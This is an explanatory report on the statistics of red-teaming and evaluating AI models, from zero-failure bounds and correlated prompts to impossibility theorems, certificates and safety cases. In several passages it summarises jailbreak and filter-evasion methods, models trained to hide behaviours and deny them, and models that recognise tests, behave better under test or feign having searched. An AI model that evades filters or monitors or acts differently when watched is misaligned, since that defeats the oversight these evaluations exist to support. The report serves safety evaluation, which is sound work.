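A lack of trials can look like good behaviour. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment on how models respond when a tool occasionally fails. At the three lowest failure rates, the random schedule produced no tool failures in any of the 90 test conditions. The researchers had predicted that the models' behaviour would change sharply when failures became rare, and a graph of the results would have seemed to confirm this. They noticed the problem only because they counted the failures.

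### The weight of a single failure

One failure in $n$ trials has its own likelihood ratio, which Kaur gives as

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}$$

For 520 prompts, and an acceptable rate half the elevated one, the two outcomes change the odds as follows:

| Elevated rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times towards the lower rate | 6.8 times towards the lower rate |
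| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times towards the lower rate | 1.5 times towards the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times towards the lower rate | 1.9 times towards the higher rate |

In the top right entry, the assistant seems safer even though it failed once. An assistant that fails once in 100 prompts would fail about five times in 520, and one that fails once in 200 would fail two or three times, so a single failure fits the lower rate better.

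Kaur calculates that finding no failures is stronger evidence than finding one if the elevated rate is above about 1 in 750, and weaker evidence if it is below. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts in the test, so with 100,000 prompts it is about 1 in 144,000.

These comparisons concern how often a model fails, but sometimes a developer wants to know whether a model can produce a certain output at all, such as working instructions for a weapon. One failure that testers can reproduce almost settles that question, while finding none is very weak evidence that the model can't produce the output.

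However, a reported failure may not be real. In *Agentic Security* (2026), an automated scorer reported many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that scorers of this type flag about 90% of successful attacks and 30% of harmless replies. If one attack in 100 succeeds, only about 3% of the flagged replies are real successes, so a person should read a reported failure before anyone gives it much weight.

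### Related prompts count for less

All these figures assume independent trials, but red teams often write a few basic prompts and produce many variations of each. As with reworded questions in a quality test, results within a group tend to agree. The design effect estimates how much information this costs:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts in each group and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 520 prompts are therefore equivalent to 520 / 3.4, or about 153, independent prompts, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%.

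Kaur describes this as a rough method and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each group of prompts has its own failure rate. That model gives a bound of about 1.2% for the same test. By either method, even a correlation of 0.1 means that the 520 prompts provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

Reports can also mix two kinds of trial, prompts and responses. Kaur's example is the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model in 2023. For four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful, so readers can't work out the failure rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

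### One campaign is one trial

A tester who sends 100 messages, choosing each one after reading the previous reply, has run one trial. The messages all depend on the same person's ideas, and a poor first guess can spoil the rest. To run a second independent trial, another tester has to start from scratch without seeing the first one's notes.

Counted this way, red-team exercises are small. If five campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on a campaign's chance of success is 45%. (The 3/n shortcut would give 60%, because it is inaccurate for such small numbers.)

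A skilled campaign can still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur replaces the two failure rates in the likelihood ratio with the campaign's chances of breaking an unsafe model and an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10% and the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their earlier value (0.1/0.9). A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

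Now suppose that the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. It succeeds more often overall, but when it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall only to two thirds of what they were. A red team's high attack success rate on other models is therefore not enough to make its null result convincing. Kaur invented these percentages to illustrate the calculation. A real team's rates are hard to measure, especially its success rate against acceptable models.

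### Whether test inputs resemble real ones

A red-team exercise that finds no failures can put an upper bound on the failure rate only for inputs like those tested. If a shop's AI assistant fails whenever a customer writes in Welsh, testers who write only in English will not find the problem, however many prompts they try.

Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.06 for similarity to the real questions. This difference is unsurprising, since most people don't ask for dangerous help. The benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

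A test can miss changes in real use even when its prompts come from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety tests with how its models behaved after release. One test used conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 failed on any of its prompts about extremism. In real use, extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

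The researchers also tried a simpler test, in which the new model wrote the next reply in ordinary conversations with an earlier model. This test predicted that extremist content would increase, though only to 1.3 per 100,000.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. Recognising a test when asked doesn't prove that the model behaved differently during it, but if it did, a null result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in production.

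### Checking that the red team can find a known weakness

Before trusting a red-team exercise that finds nothing, evaluators can give the team a positive control, a model with a known weakness that the team has to find. A guard might test a silent metal detector the same way, by walking through it with a set of keys. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical treatments, advises readers of a study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

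*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an investigator could find behaviours that researchers had hidden in 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and was trained to deny it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour after each run. Using ordinary conversation alone, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%.

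The average covers large differences between behaviours. In ordinary conversation, the agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. If the agent never reported a behaviour that a model lacked, one run without a finding would cut the odds that the model had the hidden concern to a sixteenth of their earlier value, and the odds that it tended to defer to about three quarters. The real effect would be weaker, because the agent makes ten guesses in every run and will sometimes name a behaviour that isn't there.

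The way researchers plant a weakness also affects how easy it is to find. The best tool succeeded in about 87% of runs on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but it helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. A team that passes a positive control has therefore shown only that it can find weaknesses like the planted one.

The shoe shop could make a copy of its assistant that approves a refund for any e-mail claiming to come from the warehouse, and give it to testers without telling them what is wrong. If nine out of ten campaigns found the weakness, and the real assistant had the same one, three independent campaigns would all miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if a subtler weakness had only a 10% chance of being found by each campaign, all three would miss it 73% of the time.

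### How well Kaur's argument holds up

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the upper bound dates from a 1983 medical paper. The calculations are therefore easy to check, but the numbers that go into them are more doubtful.

Kaur assumes that leading models fail about 1% of the time, since few developers publish real rates. Across four GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues' automated graders found each category of forbidden content in between 0.0001% and 0.11% of replies. On that evidence, 1% is far too high for ordinary traffic, though it may be reasonable, or even low, for prompts designed to cause trouble. GPT-5.1 produced harassment in response to 29% of OpenAI's challenging prompts but in only 0.07% of replies in ordinary traffic.

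The limit of 100,000 trials is also an assumption. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4. A null result from that many independent trials could halve the odds for failure rates down to about 1 in 500,000. But at such low rates, even a good automated grader would raise far more false alarms than it would find failures, and people would have to check them.

The required sample also depends on which two failure rates the shop compares. To distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 from one close to zero, the shop needs 230 prompts, half the number in Kaur's table. If none of them produces a failure, the odds of the higher rate fall to a tenth of what they were. If the acceptable rate is only 10% lower than the elevated one, the same reduction takes about 2,280 prompts.

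An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the likely failure rate. After 520 prompts without a failure, a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.19%. The method Williams and colleagues use, which starts with more weight on very low and very high rates, gives 0.10%. For the shop, these estimates mean 192 and 96 bad answers a day, compared with 574 at the upper bound.

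Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that supposedly neutral starting points can give conflicting advice, and that using a cautious upper bound in later decisions can lead to poor choices. A shop that hired enough staff to handle 574 complaints a day might leave most of them idle. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem in drug safety, where applying the rule of three to a side effect that no trial participant had can make it look more common than it is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend using whatever real information is available, which for the shop might include the failure rate of its previous assistant.

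### Searches that need fewer trials

Kaur's limit would change if testers could find rare failures in fewer trials. Some methods already do this by learning more from each trial than whether it passed or failed.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling. The researchers alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from the altered version, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Fifty such answers among 500 would give an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original. In the study, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

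This method requires access to the model's parameters, which a company that rents its model doesn't have. It also measures the risk of only one fixed prompt at a time, and rewording a prompt can greatly change that risk. For one harmful question to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but it rose to 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that searches in stages and needs only a model's replies. To study excessively long replies, it sends random prompts, keeps those that produced the longest replies, and tries small variations on them. If it kept the top tenth at each of three stages, the remaining prompts would represent the worst 1 in 1,000. The method estimated the probability of such behaviour with as few as 200 trials.

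This works because length is a matter of degree, so the search can use a fairly long reply as a sign that it is getting closer. A fraudulent refund either happens or doesn't, so the shop would need some measure of how close the assistant came to issuing one. RareTrap also draws its prompts from an artificial source built from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say that RareTrap's probabilities don't estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

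The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also use more information than a count of failures, although they don't cover attackers who adapt. In one set of tests on dangerous requests, the forecasts used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

These methods show that Kaur's limit is not absolute. A developer with full access to a model, or with a good graded measure of harm, can study rarer failures than a pass-or-fail benchmark allows. Kaur argues that adaptive searches could also reveal less than expected. If a model recognises a test and becomes cautious throughout, all the trials reflect that one change, and more trials reveal little about its normal behaviour. Kaur admits that this is not a proof and calls adaptive search the most important open question for the argument.

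### What a report must state

Developers rarely publish enough for readers to do these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

Williams and colleagues show how to make a null result more precise. They searched about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They had set out in advance to rule out any new kind that occurred in more than 0.00286% of replies. Misbehaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in the sample, and they assumed their search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times.

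The rule of three would have given a bound almost seven times lower, but only if the search could detect a new kind of misbehaviour from a single example. The researchers had limited evidence even for their weaker assumption. The search would have caught one fairly common fault in an earlier model, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

A report also has to say what kind of attack the result covers. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend specifying what counts as success, which goals the attackers have, and what resources and information they can use. Kaur adds the details needed to weigh the result. The shop's report on its three campaigns might contain the following:

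| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | A refund for shoes that the customer never returned |
| Attackers | Customers using chat or e-mail, with no access to the shop's software |
| Inputs left out | Photographs, and messages in languages other than English |
| Trial | One campaign by one tester, lasting up to eight hours |
| Independence | Three different testers who shared no notes |
| Grading | A program checks payments, and a person reviews each one it flags |
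| Result | No successes in three campaigns |
| Upper bound | 63% chance of success per campaign, at 95% confidence |
| Positive control | Nine of ten campaigns found the planted weakness |
| False findings | Reports of the weakness in a copy known not to have it |
| Standard for launch | The required change in the odds, chosen before the test |

If the testers had used groups of related prompts instead, the shop would also need to report the size of the groups, the correlation within them and the number of answers collected for each prompt. It could then say that the assistant probably lacks the planted weakness, but that a similar campaign might still have more than a 50% chance of getting a refund in some other way.

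## Why no red team can cover every attack

When a red team finds no successful attacks, the result supports a statistical bound only for attacks like those it tried. To rule out all other attacks, the team would have to try every possible input, which is physically impossible, or show that the language model behaves the same way on untried inputs as on the tried ones, which nobody knows how to do.

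### The number of possible inputs

If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible messages of 20 tokens, which is roughly the length of one sentence. Testing a billion messages a second since the universe began would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Many e-mails to the shoe shop are hundreds of tokens long, and the number of possible messages of that length is far larger.

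Almost all of these messages are gibberish, but there are still far too many plausible attacks to test them all. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, not counting combinations that don't fit together. Trying each combination on all 360 of their harmful requests would take 36 billion prompts per model. They ran 1,000 combinations that software picked at random and 500 that an expert chose.

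None of the 1,000 random combinations was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the 100 million possible combinations, or 300,000, could still be universal jailbreaks. This estimate is rough because the test sampled each of 23 basic strategies equally. The estimate also excludes attacks that use any building block missing from the list.

### How ordinary software gets around the problem

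A program can be testable even if it has a huge number of possible inputs. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and engineers trust such programs without trying them all.

They can do this because they know which inputs the program treats alike. Suppose the shop's website gives free delivery on orders of $50 or more. The code makes a single comparison, so every order below $50 follows the same path. A tester can try $20, $49.99, $50 and $80 and be fairly confident about the rest.

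A language model has no such comparison in its code. Every message goes through the same long calculation, and nobody can tell from the model's parameters which messages it will refuse and which it will answer. Testers can group messages by meaning instead, but a model may refuse one message and answer another that means the same thing. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, randomly changing the text of a refused request sometimes produced an answer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also describes the effects of small changes in wording as large and unpredictable.

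Models still treat messages with similar meanings similarly most of the time, so tests can estimate well enough how often customers get a bad answer. Tests are much less useful against an attacker, who looks for the exceptions.

### Estimating how many attack types remain unseen

A red team that has found some successful attacks can estimate how much it has missed. The method is Good–Turing estimation, which Kalai and colleagues applied to rare facts. The team sorts its successes into types and counts the types that occurred only once:

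$$\text{chance that the next success is of a new type} \approx \frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of successes}}$$

If a team has 200 successful attacks and 30 of them are each the only example of their type, about 15% of further successes should be of a type the team hasn't seen. This estimate comes from setting aside one of the 200 at random and treating it as the next success. The chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 199 is 30 in 200.

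The number of types found so far is a much worse guide. The table compares two hypothetical products. The first has 100 types of successful attack, all equally common. In the second, ten common types account for half of all successful attacks, and 1,000 rare types account for the other half.

| Successes so far | Types found, first product | Chance the next is new | Types found, second product | Chance the next is new |
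|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 37% | 59 | 48% |
| 200 | 87 | 13% | 105 | 45% |
| 300 | 95 | 5% | 149 | 43% |

After 100 successes, the two teams have found about the same number of types, but the first has found 63 of 100 and the second only 59 of 1,010. New types turn up more slowly as the search goes on, but *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that "slowing does not mean exhaustion". It cites two statisticians who treated Shakespeare's works as a sample of his vocabulary and estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in them.

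Small samples give unstable estimates of the chance that a model will produce a new answer. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times and gave six different answers, three of them only once. The estimated chance of a new answer is therefore 3/15, or 20%. If one of the 15 answers had been different, the estimate could have been 13% or 27%.

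More seriously, the formula assumes independent draws from one unchanging source. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011), which studies how to search several sources for rare items, therefore makes a separate estimate for each source. If the shop's 200 successes came from one security firm, the 15% describes what that firm would find next using the same methods. A fraudster with different methods is another source, and the firm's results give no information about how many new types the fraudster would find.

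Even the firm's own testers may not meet the assumption. If they repeat a trick because it worked, fewer types will appear only once and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. A team that puts every role-play attack in one group will have fewer types that appear only once than a team that sorts them by character. A team with no successful attacks can't use the formula, because it has nothing to sort.

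A claim of full coverage can mean little. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports full coverage for its automated search. It defines full coverage as finding at least one weakness in each of six categories chosen beforehand, so six successful prompts could be enough.

### Harms and users missing from the plan

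Before a red team starts, someone decides which harms, attackers and settings to test. Security specialists call these choices a threat model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) concerns the difference between the population a threat model assumes and the one a product serves.

Gaikwad gave the small open model Llama-3.1-8B 75 harmful requests in English, then machine translations of the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model judged the replies.

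| Language of the requests | Unsafe replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| Five other languages together | 35 of 375 | 9.3% |

A tester who had only the English result would have calculated a 95% upper bound of 3.9% on the rate of unsafe replies. The calculation is correct for English, but the rate in the other languages was more than twice as high. Most of the unsafe replies came from requests that included some background text. The rate across the five languages was 19% on those requests and 4% on plain ones.

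The size of the difference is uncertain. Gaikwad tested only one model. No native speakers checked the verdicts, so some of the 35 may be grading errors. The significance test treats the 375 translated prompts as independent, although they are five versions of the same 75 requests. Gaikwad presents the experiment only as proof that such a gap can exist.

Other fields have had the same problem. In 1993 the security researcher Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that almost all of it exploited faulty installation, careless procedures and similar weaknesses, while cryptographers had concentrated on the mathematics of the banks' codes. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, were in use for decades before a 2020 study drew wide attention to a fault. They missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients,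 because manufacturers had calibrated them mostly on people with light skin.

Gaikwad argues that automated attacks can't close this gap, because a program that searches a list of harms won't detect that the list is incomplete. That may be too strong, since a language model can suggest harms to add, but someone would have to ask it to and then judge whether the suggestions were realistic. Gaikwad proposes recruiting testers whose circumstances differ from the developers' and stating, for every benchmark, which languages and settings it leaves out. The shoe shop could ask its warehouse staff and Welsh-speaking customers how they would cheat it.

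### Defences that passed fixed tests

Attackers also respond to defences. A company may collect known attacks, build a defence that stops them and report that almost none of them succeed. An attacker who learns about the defence will try something else.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that relied on extra wording in the prompt had let through as few as 1% of attacks in a fixed test, but let through more than 95% when the attackers adapted. For a defence that trained the model on known attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The best of four separate filters still failed 71% of the time.

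On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. A company that relies only on automated red teaming could therefore miss attacks that people would find.

These figures don't mean that a typical attacker would beat a typical product nine times out of ten. An adaptive attacker makes many attempts at each goal, so part of the increase comes from repetition. Nasr and colleagues also assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, detailed knowledge of the defence. Against one defence, that knowledge raised the success rate from 76% to 95%. The researchers mostly tested the defences one at a time, on models that are now old.

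The results show that a low score on a fixed set of attacks is almost worthless as evidence about attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust, because even the best test can only show that evaluators tried as hard as possible to break it and failed.

### Two impossibility results and their assumptions

Some researchers have proved that certain kinds of defence must fail, but only under assumptions that real products may not meet.

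#### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Before any prompt, the bad part has a small weight α. A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis:

$$\text{odds of the bad part after prompt } s = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

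Here $P_-(s)$ and $P_+(s)$ are the probabilities that the bad part and the good part, each on its own, would produce the text $s$. Text that the bad part is much more likely to produce than the good part shifts the weight towards the bad part.

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times as likely to come from the bad part. After three sentences the odds are even, and after four the bad part has 99% of the weight. If further training made the bad part 100 times rarer, the attacker would need just one more sentence. In general, the theorem guarantees a working prompt of length

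$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

where β measures how strongly each sentence separates the two parts, and ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the bad part. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only a little.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B. They trained a copy of the model to misbehave and used it as a stand-in for the model's bad part. Their theory predicted that the original model would change its behaviour after about three sentences of the copy's text, which is roughly what happened.

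The theorem requires a model to have a bad part that stays bad whatever the prompt and remains distinguishable from the good part as the prompt grows. Nobody has shown that current models have such a part. The softmax formula gives every token some probability, so any harmful sentence is possible in principle, but that alone doesn't create a separate bad part. The theorem also doesn't rule out defences such as limiting the length of prompts, putting a filter outside the model, or trying to remove the behaviour completely so that α is zero.

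#### Filters that are weaker than the model

Companies want to screen prompts before the model reads them, using a filter that needs much less compute than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no such filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a long calculation that no one can speed up. The attacker uses the puzzle to hide a harmful request in a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request. The filter has to finish before it could solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

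This result depends on a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography, that such puzzles exist. It also depends on a model built to look for puzzles in its prompts and obey what it finds, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. The theorem proves only that such models can exist, so the shop's assistant may not be one. A filter as powerful as the model might still work, and so might a monitor that examines the model's internal calculations. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem against filters that read the model's answers, but it assumes that the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise, which isn't true of a fraudulent refund.

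Neither theorem predicts how often an attack on a real product will succeed. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a similar result for one class of defences against prompt injection, but warns against concluding that defence is futile.

### What a certificate of robustness proves

Mathematics can also help defenders. A certificate of robustness is a proof that a system's verdict stays the same for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried.

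A technique called erase-and-check can defend against an attacker who adds up to 20 tokens of confusing text to the end of a harmful request. The defender runs a filter on the whole message, then removes up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the message. One of these versions must be the original request, so if the filter flags the original request, the attack fails regardless of the added text. The 21 checks therefore cover all 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token endings.

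The proof covers only text added at the end. If the attacker can scatter 20 tokens through a message of 100, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose which 20 to remove, far too many to check. The proof also doesn't cover rewording the request or translating it into Welsh. The certificate also requires the filter to recognise the original request, and a company can establish that only by ordinary testing.

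Certification makes the system slower because it runs the filter 21 times for each message. It also blocks more harmless messages. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless messages. The real figure would be lower because the versions of each message are so similar, but it would still be above 1%.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) starts from the premise that a red team can show that the attacks it tried don't work, but not that no working attack exists. The researchers instead tried to certify classifiers over ranges of roughly similar meaning. A classifier turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The researchers drew boxes around the numbers for toxic texts, then used a mathematical solver to look for any point inside a box that the classifier would accept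 as harmless. They found such points in every configuration they tried, for all three classifiers they had trained.

A certificate would have required a box with no such points. The failure is still informative, although a point inside a box may not correspond to any text a person could write. The method also certifies only the classifier, so the model behind it would need separate evidence.

### Assurance without full coverage

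Red teaming can be useful even when its coverage is incomplete, though critics sometimes write as if it couldn't. Most security work is incomplete in the same way. A bank can't list every way to rob it, and a software company can't list every fault in its programs, but both have ways to decide whether they are safe enough.

Automation widens the search. With the same number of queries, the program built by Wei and colleagues found 47 weaknesses in an open model, while human experts found 12. Automated results can also show where a system is weak. For the two models that Timm and colleagues broke, the random combinations tended to do best on the same models and subjects as the expert's. A company could therefore use a cheap random search to decide where to send its experts, though this would be less useful against a strong model, where the search finds nothing.

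#### Measuring the effort needed to find a break

Safe makers give a safe a rating, such as 15 or 30 minutes, for how long it withstands a skilled person with tools, rather than claiming that it is impossible to open. AI testers have begun to do something similar.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Since every system would fail a pass-or-fail test, the institute also records how long its experts needed. For two systems released six months apart, the time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, whereas the second required a new one.

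The effort needed to jailbreak a single model can vary greatly with the type of harm. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. A company that quoted only the five-hour figure would give a misleading picture of the whole product. The institute also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so a customer can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to break.

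Times like these are less precise than they look. If an expert is equally likely to find a break in any hour of work, a single search that took 7 hours is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 2 to 277 hours. Several experts would have to work separately to narrow that range.

Measures of effort can also go out of date. Human red teamers spent more than 3,700 hours attacking a defence system from Anthropic and found only one fully successful attack. The AI Security Institute later defeated the system with an automated method. FAR.AI's dollar estimates leave out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the result for the two strongest models as "not a certificate of safety".

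#### Layers and permissions

Adding safeguards makes a successful attack harder to find if the safeguards fail on different inputs. Two filters trained on the same examples may miss mostly the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues still got past defences that combined several filters. Timm and colleagues recommend mixing methods that use different information. For example, one filter might check the customer's message and another the model's answer, while a monitor checks the model's internal signals. A disguised request may get past the first filter but still produce an answer that the second one flags.

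A company can get a firmer guarantee by limiting what the model can do. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) explain why in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They consider a model that could write any text and a filter that must block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. Such a filter exists only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rule. No such algorithm exists for rules about what a program will do when it runs. Their theorem doesn't apply to models with a limit on the length of their answers, and it gives no estimate of how often a real filter will be wrong.

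Rules about actions are different. A program can enforce a list of forbidden actions perfectly if the list is exact and the program checks every action before it happens and can block it. The program doesn't have to interpret the text that led to the action.

The shoe shop can apply this to refunds by having its payment program reject any refund unless the warehouse has scanned the returned shoes, and send the money only to the card that paid for them. Then none of the 10⁹⁴ possible messages could make the assistant refund shoes that nobody returned. This guarantee covers even attacks that no one has thought of, as long as the assistant has no other way to move money and the warehouse records are correct. An attacker who can make the assistant alter those records could still get a refund without returning the shoes.

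Permissions don't stop false statements, such as a wrong return period. To prevent those, a filter would have to judge the text itself.

#### Safety cases

A company can bring these different kinds of evidence together in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write such arguments for railways and nuclear plants. Amer and colleagues ask anyone who makes a safety claim to distinguish guarantees that they have proved from reliability that they have measured and from expectations that they haven't tested. Part of the shop's safety case might look like this:

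| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The assistant can't pay a refund for shoes that nobody returned | Guaranteed by the payment program, if every payment goes through it |
| A skilled attacker needs at least a day to make the assistant promise a refund against the rules | Measured in separate timed campaigns by five testers, in English only |
| Hidden instructions in customers' photographs don't affect the assistant | Expected, but nobody has tested it |

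A new jailbreak wouldn't affect the first claim, but it could disprove the second, and the shop might then have to honour some improper promises. The shop has no evidence for the third claim, so it could ask its next red team to test photographs, or have staff handle them until then.

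## How a live system departs from the one that was tested

The shoe shop's safety case describes the assistant that the shop tested. After launch, the provider may update the model, a manager may rewrite the help pages, and customers may start asking about different things. Some of these changes make the answers worse, while others alter the assistant's average score without changing the assistant.

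| What changes | How it shows in the shop's data | What the shop could mistake it for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A sudden shift on many kinds of question, often with longer or shorter answers | The effect of the shop's own prompt edit that week |
| Serving software or hardware | Bad answers for some customers or at some hours | Ordinary run-to-run inconsistency |
| System prompt | A shift in tone, length or refusals from the moment of the edit | A new model version |
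| Retrieved documents and tools | Wrong answers on one subject, or more failed tool calls | Hallucination |
| Mix of customers | A lower average, with the same score on each kind of question | A worse model |
| Attackers who learn | Many similar messages from new accounts, or unexplained refunds | A fall in quality, or a busy sales day |

### When the traffic changes but the assistant does not

Suppose the shop has improved its assistant since launch, and 95% of answers are now good. Four fifths of the questions are about deliveries, where 97% of answers are good, and the rest are about returns, where 87% are. After the January sales, returns grow to two fifths of all questions. The share of good answers drops to 93% (0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 87%), although the assistant is as good at each kind of question as before. More customers are getting bad answers, but the shop should work on its answers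 about returns instead of looking for a fault at the provider.

A burst of attacks can lower the score by the same amount. On an ordinary day, 95,000 of 100,000 questions get a good answer. If fraudsters add 2,150 requests for refunds they aren't owed and the assistant refuses them all, every refusal counts as bad under a rubric based on whether the customer got what they wanted. The score falls to 93% (95,000 out of 102,150). If the assistant had paid all the fraudsters, the score would have been 95.1%.

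Changes to documents can be just as misleading. If someone updates the returns page but leaves an old figure in a footnote, the assistant may repeat the old figure, and a grader will probably call it a hallucination. The shop can tell an outdated source from a hallucination only if it stores each answer with the text the assistant retrieved.

### New versions and hosted models

A newer model isn't always better at a particular job. *The Moving Target*, a 2026 audit of open chat models, compared successive generations on trustworthiness tests. Scores changed by an average of 8 points, of which sampling noise alone would explain about 2, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

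Commercial models have also changed a lot. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026), in *GardenBench*, cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. However, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that the study compared two openly different versions. A company can usually avoid that kind of change by requesting a version by its dated name (pinning), until the provider retires that version.

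The evidence is mixed on whether a pinned version always behaves the same. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the same version, used as a grader, gave opposite results in May and June 2026, with eight runs each time. The paper attributes this to a silent update. That is plausible, but this is a single case, and a change in the serving software might have had the same effect.

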